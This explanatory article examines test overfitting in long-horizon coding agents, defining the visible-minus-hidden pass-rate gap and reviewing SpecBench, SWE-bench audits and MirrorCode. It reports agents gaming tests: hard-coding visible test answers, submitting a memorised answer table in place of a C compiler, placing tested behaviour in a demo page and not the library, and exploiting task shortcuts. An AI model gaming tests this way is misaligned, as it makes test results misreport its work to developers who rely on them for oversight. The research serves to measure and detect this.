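# Test overfitting in long-horizon coding agents: why passing visible tests diverges from correctness as programs grow

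## What does it mean for code to overfit its tests?

Code overfits its tests when it passes the tests its author can run but is too narrow to meet the specification, the written description of what the program must do. Researchers documented test overfitting in automated program repair before large language models existed. It has become a bigger concern with coding agents, language models that write, run and revise code by themselves over many steps. On a long-horizon task, which takes hours of agent work or thousands of lines of code, an agent can deliver a program that passes every test it could see but fails other tests of the same specification.

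### The agent's loop

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a harness, that runs the tool calls the model outputs, such as shell commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same kind of cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, for example by running tests.

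To build a program, an agent reads the specification, writes some code, runs the tests, reads the failures, then edits the code and runs the tests again. The output of failing tests goes into the model's prompt for the next edit, so each revision depends on which tests failed and how much detail the failure messages contained.

In an ordinary session, the loop stops when Claude judges that it has finished the task or needs more context, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*. Passing all the tests is the most obvious reason to judge the task finished. Some experimenters set an explicit stopping rule. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had their agent revise its program against the supplied tests and its own tests for up to five rounds.

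### What a passing suite establishes

A test pairs an input with an expected result. Running the test means giving the program the input and comparing its output with the expected result. Code can overfit its tests because a test suite is a finite collection of such pairs, while a specification usually covers far more inputs than anyone can list.

Suppose the specification reads: given any list of numbers, return the same numbers in ascending order, keeping repeats. The agent can see three tests:

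- [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3]
- [9, 4] should give [4, 9]
- [7, 0, 5] should give [0, 5, 7]

There are 1,111 lists of at most three single digits, and the visible tests specify the correct output for only three of them. A program can do anything on the other 1,108 and still pass. Even if each of those inputs allowed just one right output and one wrong one, 2^1108 different behaviours (a number with 334 digits) would pass all three tests, and only one would be correct. The tests alone therefore do very little to single out the right program. An agent doesn't pick among these behaviours at random, because it also has the specification and has seen many sorting functions.

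One program in that enormous set is a correct sort. A second converts the list to a set data structure before sorting it, which removes duplicates. A third stores the three visible inputs with their answers and returns an empty list for every other input.

All three programs pass every visible test. There are also five hidden tests, which the agent never sees and which are used only to grade the finished program. Their inputs are [8, 6, 2], [4], [1, 2, 3], [2, 2, 1] and [5, 0, 5]. The second program fails the last two, where a number repeats, and the third fails all five.

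| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | 3 of 3 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 points |
| Sort that loses repeats | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 40 points |
| Stored answers | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 100 points |

Programs like the stored-answers one occur in practice. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, eleven runs ended development with scores of at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on held-out ones. One of the eleven had hard-coded its two visible cases.

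### The gap, and how to misread it

The last column of the table is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate:

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap this way for a single program. Sion and April use a stricter version: the probability that a program passes every visible test minus the probability that it passes every hidden test. Averaged over the three sorting programs, the first formula gives 47 points and the second gives 67, because all three programs pass the whole visible suite but only one passes the whole hidden suite. The same subtraction works for scores that aren't pass rates. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to engineering tasks scored on speed, cost or accuracy, and finds that fourteen recent models score on average 18 points higher on the cases they were given than on hidden ones.

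The gap means little without the two pass rates, because a broken program can also have a gap of zero. A fourth sorting program that crashes on every input would pass 0% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones, so its gap would be zero, the same as that of the correct sort. On a task to build a C compiler, Zhao and colleagues report gaps of zero for compilers that did not work, while the median run had a gap of 55 points. Gaps can also be negative. A program that returns its input unchanged fails all three visible tests but passes two of the hidden ones, [4] and [1, 2, 3], for a gap of −40 points.

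High scores on both suites don't prove that a program is correct either, because the hidden suite is also finite. Without the two hidden tests that contain repeated numbers, the second program would score 100% on both suites despite having the same bug.

A positive gap can have causes other than overfitting, as Cole and colleagues warn about their own results. The hidden cases may be harder, the scoring may differ, runs may vary by chance, or the two sets of cases may differ by design. Two of their tasks deliberately supply practice data from a different domain, and excluding those two reduces the average gap from 18 points to 12. Hidden tests can also check behavior that the specification doesn't define. In a pilot by Sion and April on 20 short programming tasks, the agent failed the hidden tests on only one task, and those tests required a particular result for a negative input that the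 specification had left open. Likewise, if a hidden test gave the sorting function a list of words, a correct number sort might fail without having overfit.

### Fitting a program without training a model

The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit a set of examples. A model overfits when it fits those examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, which is why researchers hold some data back for a final check.

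A coding agent can overfit its tests without any change to its weights during the task, because the code is what fits the tests too narrowly. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, make this point about their own study of bug fixes, which used existing models without further training. The visible tests act as the training examples, the program as the model being trained, and the loop of testing and revising as the fitting process.

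One of their examples shows a single round of that loop. Django, a Python web framework, had a bug that displayed stored JSON data with the wrong quotation marks. A model's first patch failed a visible test that used one simple value. After seeing the failure, the model revised the patch, and the new version passed. But the new version also displayed a blank placeholder for any value that could not be converted to JSON, a case the visible test didn't cover. A hidden test required such a value to be written out as text.

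*COBALT* (2026) describes a related behaviour called in-context reward hacking, where a model that keeps refining its output in response to incomplete or noisy feedback can drift away from the behaviour its developers wanted, without any change to its parameters.

Because overfitting to tests resembles overfitting in machine learning, it can be measured the same way, with held-out examples. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had agents improve a program that works on recordings of Quran recitation. In the first study, the agents optimised a single score, which could rise because the algorithm was better or because more answers had been memorised. The second study used a fixed split, with 151 examples for the agents to optimise against and 107 held back. It also removed the expected answers from the failure report, since the agents could memorise them.

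The analogy is limited because a coding agent has the specification, whereas a model in training often has only its examples. The agent that lost the repeated numbers could have read in the specification that it should keep them. The model's weights stay fixed during the task, but earlier training may have left it with habits that affect overfitting. Cole and colleagues suggest that training which rewards passing visible tests might explain why some models fit their practice cases more than others do, but they call this speculative and did not test it.

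The loop does not always produce an overfitted program. In Sion and April's main study, an agent built three small services five times each, working from a specification of ten requirements for each service. All fifteen final programs passed both the visible and the hidden test suites. Sion and April think a strong model and precise specifications may have suppressed overfitting, and they note that others have found it in larger tasks.

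### Overfitting and reward hacking

Much of the research on this subject uses another term, reward hacking, from reinforcement learning (training models by reward). It means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, and it often implies that the system exploited a loophole. Storing the answers to the visible tests and disabling a failing test are both clear examples, although disabling a test doesn't involve fitting code to it.

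The sort function that drops repeated elements is harder to classify, because a careless programmer could write it in good faith. It still counts as test overfitting, since the term applies whenever code passes the visible tests but doesn't meet the specification, regardless of the cause.

Researchers disagree about whether test overfitting is distinct from reward hacking. Ahmed and colleagues treat them as related but separate. Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, even though they describe one of the most common causes of that gap, features that work alone but not together, as unintentional.

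In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library. In twelve runs, the agents could run 222 tests that checked the library's behaviour through a demonstration page. In seven of those runs, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. All seven passed at least 221 tests. Ma and colleagues decline to call this reward hacking because a correct library would pass every test and the agents could not read the tests' source code, but they do write that the agent "overfits". More tests of the same kind, hidden or not, would have missed the fault, since the demonstration page behaved correctly.

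Cole and colleagues counted exploits separately from outcomes. They searched 2,912 runs for attempts to raise the score without doing the intended work and found them in 38. Even if each of those runs had a 100-point gap, together they would account for less than two points of the 18-point average gap. The rest must come from something other than exploitation that the reviewers could recognise.

### Why so much rests on the tests

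A reader can check the second sorting program in a few seconds by noticing that it uses a set and asking what happens to repeated values. Nobody can check tens of thousands of lines that an agent wrote overnight in the same way. On Cole and colleagues' tasks, the best-scoring model processed an average of 211 million tokens (fragments of words or code) per attempt. Zhao and colleagues argue that once agents produce more code than any developer can review, the automated test suite is effectively the only oversight. Sion and April also argue that line-by-line review cannot keep pace, and conclude that people will have to examine evidence about the code instead of the code itself.

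When a coding agent revises a program until it passes a set of tests, those tests both guide the revisions and give the developer grounds for trusting the result. Using the tests to guide revisions makes them weaker evidence of correctness, because the finished program will pass them whether or not it works in cases they don't cover.

Agents often also write their own tests, which can share the program's mistakes. Sion and April point out that code and tests based on the same misreading of the specification will agree with each other and both be wrong. For example, an agent that believed sorting should remove repeats might add a fourth test, in which [2, 2, 1] should give [1, 2]. The developer would then see all four tests pass.

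## How do researchers measure the gap?

The hard part of measuring the gap is writing hidden tests that a correct program would pass and an overfitted one would fail. Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench to measure the gap on programs ranging from small parsers to an operating system.

### How SpecBench works

In each SpecBench task, an agent builds a whole program, such as a spreadsheet, a Game Boy emulator or a C compiler. It starts from a written specification, visible tests and stub code (named functions that don't do anything yet). Each task also has a hidden test suite and a reference implementation, a working program that passes every test in both suites. The references range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. Zhao and colleagues measure task size by the length of the reference, and they report that the gap grows with task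 size.

Six of the tasks show the range. The last column gives how much one hidden test changes the hidden pass rate, in percentage points.

| Task | Language | Reference length (lines) | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Weight of one hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON parser | Python | 1,500 | 45 | 178 | 0.6 points |
| Regular-expression engine | Python | 5,000 | 40 | 125 | 0.8 points |
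| Spreadsheet engine | Python | 10,000 | 34 | 90 | 1.1 points |
| SQL database | C | 30,000 | 15 | 11 | 9.1 points |
| C compiler | C | 50,000 | 46 | 299 | 0.3 points |
| Operating system kernel | C | 110,000 | 36 | 38 | 2.6 points |

The visible tests exercise the features in the specification one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For the SQL database, the visible tests separately check four features of the query language: SELECT picks columns, JOIN combines rows from two tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. A hidden test might join an employees table to a departments table, group the result by a column from the departments table, and filter the groups with HAVING. The specification already covers all four features, so the query adds no new requirement, but it works only if the code for GROUP BY can find a column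 that JOIN brought in.

Each run combines an ordinary coding agent with an outer search strategy that decides which version of the program the agent revises next. At every step, the agent gets a separate workspace and ten minutes to work, or twenty minutes on compiler tasks. SpecBench then runs the visible tests and passes the score back to the search strategy. It also runs the hidden tests, but only records the results. The public code has settings for 5, 10, 25 or 50 steps, so the longest setting allows a little over eight hours of agent time on most tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that a run using their tree-shaped search strategy usually finishes in two to four hours.

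Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with several models from other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Zhao and colleagues report 2,046 runs, which took 2,739 hours of computing time and cost $38,904 in model usage fees. Codex cost about $51 per run, compared with about $3 for Claude Code and $2 for OpenCode.

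### Figures that do not add up

Some of these totals don't match their parts. The paper describes 30 tasks, but its task table has 31 rows. The table gives totals of 1,779 visible and 2,783 hidden tests, but its rows add up to 1,733 and 2,749. The runs for the three agents add up to 1,912, which is 134 fewer than the stated total. Their hours and costs are also below the stated totals, by 183 hours and $5,446. A fourth agent missing from the table would explain all three shortfalls, but that is a guess.

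The SQL database results contain a smaller mismatch. Zhao and colleagues report a hidden pass rate of 35% for one program, but the table lists only 11 hidden tests for that task. Passing three would give 27%, and four would give 36%.

The project's public code repository doesn't resolve these discrepancies. It lists the same 31 rows and totals under the description "30 tasks", and it has no numbered releases. The errors don't affect the definition of the gap, and they are small compared with the gaps of tens of points in the paper. But anyone trying to reproduce an average over all the tasks would need to know which 30 it covers.

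### Would a correct program pass both suites?

The measure assumes, as Zhao and colleagues state explicitly, that a program that follows the specification will pass both suites and have a gap near zero. The reference implementations give this some support, because each one passes every test, which shows that the two suites don't contradict each other. This doesn't show that every correct program would pass. A large gap also doesn't prove that a program overfit the visible tests, since the hidden tests may be harder.

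To see how difficulty enters the measure, imagine a third suite made of variants of the visible tests. These tests would also check one feature at a time, but with inputs that the agent has never seen. The gap then splits into two parts:

Δ = (s_visible − s_variants) + (s_variants − s_hidden)

The difference in scores between the visible tests and their variants shows how closely the program fits the particular tests the agent could run. This is the nearest equivalent to overfitting in machine learning. The difference in scores between the variants and the hidden tests shows how much worse the program does when features have to work together. SpecBench reports only the sum of these two differences.

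A program can have a sizeable gap even if the agent hasn't fitted it to particular tests. Suppose each feature gives the right result on 90% of inputs, whether or not the agent has seen them, and the features fail independently. If each visible test uses one feature, the program will pass about 90% of the visible tests and about 90% of their variants. A hidden test that combines four features needs all four to work, so the program will pass only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of those. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the hidden tests being harder.

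An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that difficulty accounts for part of the gap. When they added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap barely changed on several tasks. They take this as a sign that those combinations are hard to implement, and not just that the agents lacked feedback about them.

The hidden suite for the C compiler also tests a kind of behaviour that the visible suite leaves out. Of its 299 tests, 61 are invalid programs that the compiler must reject, whereas the visible tests cover individual language features such as arithmetic, pointers and control flow. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one could pass all the visible tests and still score only 80% on the hidden ones. It would have this 20-point gap even though its features worked together correctly.

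The hidden failures are still real. A database that can't group by a joined column is broken, and a user who relied on its visible score would overestimate it. The gap is a reasonable measure of how far visible tests overstate correctness, as long as the hidden tests are fair, but it is a poorer measure of how narrowly an agent fitted its code to the visible tests.

### Other ways to take the measurement

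Hidden tests that are variants of the visible ones keep the difficulty closer to constant. Sion and April used this design in their pilot on short programming tasks from EvalPlus, which adds tests to two older sets of programming problems. The original tests were visible and the extended suite was hidden, and both suites called the same function with different inputs. But the pilot had only one failure, so there were too few faulty programs to study.

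*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports the share of programs that failed hidden tests after passing all the visible ones, which covered both ordinary function and security. This share ranged from 5.6% to 18.8%, depending on the method. One program for checking web addresses passed every visible test but failed on hidden addresses with many subdomains or with a user name before the site name. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts passed the visible tests in all 55 cases, so the feedback loop had no failures to correct, but five of the programs failed the hidden tests.

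Counting only programs that passed the visible suite keeps broken programs from hiding overfitting, as they can when one pass rate is subtracted from the other. But the statistic doesn't show how many programs passed that suite, so a method could have a low failure rate simply because very few of its programs did. The percentages also can't be compared directly with SpecBench's gaps, which measure the difference between two pass rates on much larger programs.

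A third approach avoids the need for a second set of tests. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, compare scores on the same task with and without a shortcut:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score the agent gets by using the shortcut, and S_intended is its score on the same task without the shortcut. Because the task is the same, its difficulty cancels out in the comparison. In one task Shao and colleagues examined, the agent had to design an efficient sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any input). The task description pointed to a published optimal design, which the agent submitted for full marks. Its record showed no sign that it had searched for a design itself. Across the cases where the researchers had a score for comparison, shortcuts raised scores by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

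Shao and colleagues' measure, G, can be calculated only when there is a shortcut to remove before rerunning the task. If an agent writes GROUP BY without making it work with JOIN, there is nothing to remove. G therefore suits deliberate exploits. SpecBench's gap also captures programs that are narrow by accident, but it can't distinguish them from deliberate exploits. Other evidence may distinguish them better. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of reward hacking, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

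### Hidden tests that reject correct programs

Researchers call a test overspecified when it requires a detail that the specification leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message, and so rejects correct programs that implement that detail differently.

Overspecified tests tend to make the gap look larger than it is. If a visible test requires a particular error message, the agent can copy the wording from the failure, but it has to guess the wording if only a hidden test requires it. If one hidden test in ten depends on an arbitrary detail like this, a fully correct program that matches none of those details would pass all the visible tests and 90% of the hidden ones, a gap of 10 points.

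The best evidence that tests can reject valid fixes comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in open-source Python projects. The model sees the bug report and the code but not the tests that grade its fix. Those tests come from the change that originally fixed the bug, so they may check for details specific to that fix. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the problems, partly to remove those whose tests rejected valid fixes. Three engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

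Many remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of how the original programmer had written the fix. For pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail before any of the checks ran.
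- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. A change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate bugs, and the tests covered all three. The task description mentioned only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that a strong model had trouble with. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark of 500. Those 82 could still distort comparisons between the best models, because these models solve most of the other problems and differ mainly on the hard ones.

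Models can also pass overspecified tests from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a parameter with that name. A model with no information about that version would have had little chance of passing, even if it could fix the bug.

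Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overspecified tests across the whole benchmark. For each problem, they asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write after reading the specification but not the tests or the original fix. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 4, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged a problem as overspecified when both gave it at least 3. On problems already known from earlier evidence to be overspecified or sound, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

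The method flagged 117 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. In one of them, a form for choosing dates crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The hidden test required the repaired form to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which wasn't in the bug report. The method also flagged 35% of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement in February 2026. According to Aggarwal and Hu, OpenAI estimated in July that about 30% of those problems were broken.

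A language model can be wrong when it flags a problem, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran the code. They had a model loosen test requirements that the specification left open, then retested 2,186 fixes that had failed only the tests written for the bug in question, and 61% passed. Loosening even a fair test lets more fixes pass, so they repeated the process on problems that neither model had flagged, where 29% of the failed fixes passed.

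The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flags identify real problems in the tests, but the 61% probably overstates how many of the fixes were correct, because some loosened tests also accept wrong answers. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the effect on scores as an upper limit. They also point out that one of the two models that flagged the tests was the one that loosened them.

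### Hide the test cases, not the requirements

These findings imply that when researchers measure the gap with hidden tests, those tests should check only what the specification requires. For example, if the specification says that a sort must keep repeated numbers, any list with repeats is a fair hidden test. A hidden test that requires a particular error message is unfair if the specification doesn't mention error messages.

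Applying the rule takes some judgment, because no specification spells out everything. Aggarwal and Hu accept details that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard error type or a pattern the existing code follows. They object when a test accepts only one of several reasonable choices. By that standard, SpecBench's combined SQL queries are fair, since anyone who reads about JOIN and GROUP BY would expect to use them together. The 61 invalid C programs are fair if the agent's specification makes clear that a compiler must reject them.

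Some studies hide requirements as well as test cases. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which teams of coding agents turn recurring problems into shared working rules, and it describes its hidden cases as testing "withheld requirements". With the full system, the agents passed 25.9% of the visible cases and 17.3% of the hidden ones. If the agents had no way of knowing what the hidden cases required, that 8.6-point difference can't be read as overfitting. This matters less for the study's main purpose, which was to compare ways of organising agents, because all the agents faced the same hidden cases.

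Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that SpecBench has limits even when its hidden tests are fair. A small gap shows only that a program handles the combinations they tested, and the benchmark covers a limited set of tasks, agents and search strategies. It is unclear whether the same failures appear in larger real projects. A hidden suite may also fail to check whether the agent built the software the user requested, as with the demonstration pages that Ma and colleagues found. In the same experiment, agents that could not run the tests left the library incomplete instead.

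The reference implementations can't rule out overspecified tests in SpecBench either, because a reference will always pass a test that enforces one of its own arbitrary choices. A stronger check would run the hidden tests on a second correct program, written by someone who had seen only the specification. For some tasks, established software could serve as that program with minor changes. If a mature SQL database failed one of the 11 hidden SQL tests, the first step would be to check whether the test was overspecified.

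## How fast does the gap grow with program size?

On SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 percentage points each time the reference implementation gets ten times longer. Zhao and colleagues write that the average gap also rises with size, but they don't say how quickly.

### What the 27 points describe

Zhao and colleagues plotted each run's gap against the length of the task's reference implementation. The 90th percentile of the gap grows by 27 points per tenfold increase in code according to the main text and the plot's caption, and by 28 according to the abstract. The one-point difference hardly matters, but the abstract refers only to "the gap" and doesn't mention the 90th percentile, so someone who read only the abstract would think that a typical program's gap grows this fast.

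A fixed number of points per tenfold increase means that the gap follows the logarithm of the length:

G₉₀(L) = G₉₀(L₀) + 27 × log₁₀(L / L₀)

Here G₉₀(L) is the 90th-percentile gap on tasks whose reference has L lines, and L₀ is a comparison length. Doubling the length adds about 8 points to this gap, going from 5,000 lines to 50,000 adds 27, and going from the 1,500-line JSON parser to the 110,000-line operating system kernel adds about 50.

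The gap grows by that many points in the bad cases, not in every program. Suppose ten agents attempt a 5,000-line task, and eight of the programs have gaps of 5 points while the other two have gaps of 15. On a 50,000-line task, eight programs could again have gaps of 5 points while the other two have gaps of 42. The 90th-percentile gap would rise by 27 points and the average by about 5, but most of the programs would be no worse.

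In SpecBench, typical gaps seem to be larger on at least some of the long tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that the worst gap on tasks under 10,000 lines was 21 points. On the C compiler, whose reference has 50,000 lines, the median gap under their tree-shaped search strategy was 55 points, more than twice the worst gap on the short tasks.

It is hard to derive a slope for the average gap from the trend in the bad cases. Claude Code's gaps were roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the search strategy. If those figures are averages that weight every task equally, and no short task has a gap above 21 points, then Claude Code's gap on the remaining tasks must average at least 52 points. But the trend line meant to describe the bad cases starts at 21 points for 5,000 lines of code and rises 27 points per tenfold increase, so it reaches only 48 points at 50,000 lines. Either the Claude Code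 figures cover only some of the tasks, or many gaps on longer tasks are well above the trend line.

### How well the line fits

The fit has an R² of 0.21, meaning that length accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the data. The rest comes from other differences between tasks and runs. Zhao and colleagues call length a coarse proxy. They write that some of their small tasks involve difficult interactions between features, while some of the large ones divide easily into separate parts.

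The slope is published without a margin of error. If each of the 30 tasks contributed one point to the fit (the 90th percentile of its runs), the R² gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 7 to 47 points per tenfold increase in program size. The gap would still clearly grow with size, but the rate could be a quarter of the published figure or nearly double it.

Zhao and colleagues may instead have fitted the line to individual runs, which would make the interval look much narrower. That precision would be misleading, because all the runs on a task share the same reference length. Another hundred attempts at the C compiler would not show how large the gap is for other 50,000-line programs. The task table lists only 14 different lengths, all rounded, and five tasks are listed at exactly 5,000 lines. Only two tasks have shorter references, and only four have references of 50,000 lines or more,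 so a few programs strongly influence the slope.

The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The average reference in the long group is about nine times as long as in the short group, which on the fitted line would add only 26 points. But a single run can set a maximum. For example, one agent on the C compiler task submitted a table of memorised answers instead of a compiler, and its run had a gap of 97 points. The maxima are therefore a poor guide to the rate of growth, though they do show that near-total failure despite a good visible score happened on long tasks and not on short ones.

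The line also can't continue indefinitely, because the gap can't exceed 100 points. SpecBench has no task above 110,000 lines, so it gives no direct evidence about programs with a million lines.

### What else changes with size

SpecBench compares different programs, and the long ones differ from the short ones in more than length. The table below combines Zhao and colleagues' averages for their three size groups with counts from their list of tasks.

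| | Short tasks (under 10,000 lines) | Medium tasks (10,000 to 25,000) | Long tasks (25,000 and over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reference length (lines) | 5,100 | 13,800 | 45,600 |
| Average number of visible tests | 53 | 66 | 54 |
| Visible tests per 1,000 reference lines | 10.4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Tasks in Python | 7 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 9 |
| Fewest hidden tests on any task | 50 | 23 | 11 |

The most serious complication is test density, the number of visible tests per 1,000 lines of the reference. It falls from about 10 on short tasks to about 5 on medium tasks and about 1 on long ones. Individual tasks differ even more. The JSON parser has 30 tests per 1,000 lines, while the operating system kernel has one per 3,000.

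Test density falls because the number of visible tests stays roughly the same while the programs get longer. On average, a task with ten times as much code has about a tenth as many tests per line. The 27 points could come from having more code to get right, from having fewer checks on each part of it, or from both. SpecBench's data can't separate these effects. The experiment in which Zhao and colleagues added visible tests doesn't separate them either, because those tests combined several features, so the kind of test changed along with the number.

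The trend SpecBench measured applies to developers who supply about 50 tests regardless of program size. It may overstate the danger when the test suite grows with the program.

Programming language also varies with program size. Seven of the nine short tasks are in Python, while eight of the nine long ones are in C and one is in Go. C usually needs more lines than Python for the same behaviour, so some of the extra length comes from the language rather than a larger specification. C programs also manage their own memory, and one memory error can crash a program on many inputs. A separate fit to the 16 C tasks, which range from 5,000 to 110,000 lines, would remove language as a factor, but the paper doesn't include one.

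The agents also had little extra time for the larger tasks, since only the compiler tasks allowed longer steps. Runs with the tree-shaped search strategy usually took up to four hours. To match the length of the reference in that time, an agent would have to write about 6 lines a minute for the JSON parser and about 460 for the kernel. A correct program can be much shorter than the reference, but an agent with too little time might pass the visible tests and leave the rest of the specification unfinished. More time could reduce a gap that arose this way.

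Time does affect scores on other long tasks. Cole and colleagues ran six models on their engineering tasks with limits from 1/128 of the full time to all of it, and every model scored higher with more time. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap.

Some of the long tasks have very few hidden tests, which makes their gaps noisier. Suppose many agents write programs that each handle 70% of all possible feature combinations, and that each test passes or fails independently. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 14 points on the SQL database's 11 hidden tests, but only about 3 points on the JSON parser's 178. The extra spread raises the 90th-percentile gap even when the average stays the same. But this noise can't explain the C compiler's median gap of 55 points, because that task has 299 hidden tests, more than any other.

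### The length of the reference, not of the agent's program

An agent's program may be much shorter or longer than the reference. In one run on the C compiler task, an agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, less than a sixth of the reference's length. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, a gap of 10 points. Later in the run, the agent produced the 2,900-line table of memorised answers. The search strategy selected the table over the compiler, so the run counts in the trend as a 50,000-line case with a gap of 97 points.

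A program much longer than the reference can also have a modest gap. Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 14.5 points in a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier under human supervision. This result isn't cleanly comparable with the other runs, because the compiler's developers had tested it on a large public collection of C programs, and about half of SpecBench's hidden compiler tests come from the same collection.

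The trend therefore means that agents tend to leave larger gaps on tasks that call for larger programs. It isn't evidence that a single program's gap widens by 27 points as it grows from 5,000 lines to 50,000. Testing that would require measuring the same program repeatedly as an agent extended it.

### MirrorCode, a second benchmark that varies size

The research institute Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, developed another benchmark of large programs. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced preliminary results in April, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) announced the full benchmark in June.

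In each MirrorCode task, an agent rebuilds an existing command-line program without access to its source code or the internet. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the original that it can run on any input but not read. The new program must print exactly what the original prints.

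According to Epoch AI, each program has hundreds to thousands of tests. The agent can run some of them as it works, but on average 34% stay hidden. Epoch AI hides tests mainly so that a program that just returns stored answers will fail. Scoring happens in a separate environment without the original program, so the agent can't pass by calling it.

MirrorCode's hidden tests come from the same collection as its visible ones, so they are closer to new variants of the visible tests than to SpecBench's hidden tests, which combine features. The difference between MirrorCode's visible and hidden scores would therefore be a fairly direct measure of how closely a program had been fitted to particular tests. However, Epoch AI's benchmark pages don't give the two scores separately. They report the share of programs a model solves, which means passing every test.

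Success on this measure falls sharply with size. Epoch AI divides the programs into small, medium and large groups. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that all the models tested reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, but none solved any of the large ones, even with more resources than most benchmarks allow. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Overall, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the programs, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%.

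The success rate can fall as programs grow even if the gap doesn't widen, if larger programs have more tests to pass. Suppose a model's programs give the right answer on 99.9% of tests, visible or hidden, whatever the size of the program, and that failures are independent. The gap is then zero on average, but a program with 500 tests has about a 61% chance of passing all of them, and a larger program with 2,000 tests has about a 14% chance.

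The gotree task shows how strict the rule is. Gotree is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands, and Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so under the benchmark's rule they didn't solve the task. The remaining failure involved an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates.

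That score means any gap must be very small. If gotree had the average share of hidden tests, about 680 of its 2,001 tests were hidden. Even if the one failure was among those, the hidden pass rate would be 99.85% and the gap about 0.15 points. Gotree's length would put it in SpecBench's medium group, so at least one program of that size had practically no gap of the kind MirrorCode could detect.

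The pass rates of other unsuccessful attempts are much less informative. The Decoder reports that programs which fail to meet the standard typically still pass at least 90% of the tests. If a program passes exactly 90% and 34% of the tests are hidden, its gap could be anywhere from −15 points, if every failure is on a visible test, to 29 points, if every failure is on a hidden one. We would need separate scores for the visible and hidden tests to know where the large programs fall in that range.

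Several features of MirrorCode would tend to keep the gap small. Gotree has roughly 80 visible tests per 1,000 lines, again assuming the average split, compared with about 5 for SpecBench's medium tasks. The agent can also run the original program to get correct expected results for as many extra tests as it likes. A SpecBench agent can write extra tests too, but it has to work out the expected results from the specification. Gotree's near-perfect score fits the idea that length alone doesn't produce a large gap when an agent has plenty of reliable feedback. But Gotree is a single program that Epoch AI picked out as a success.

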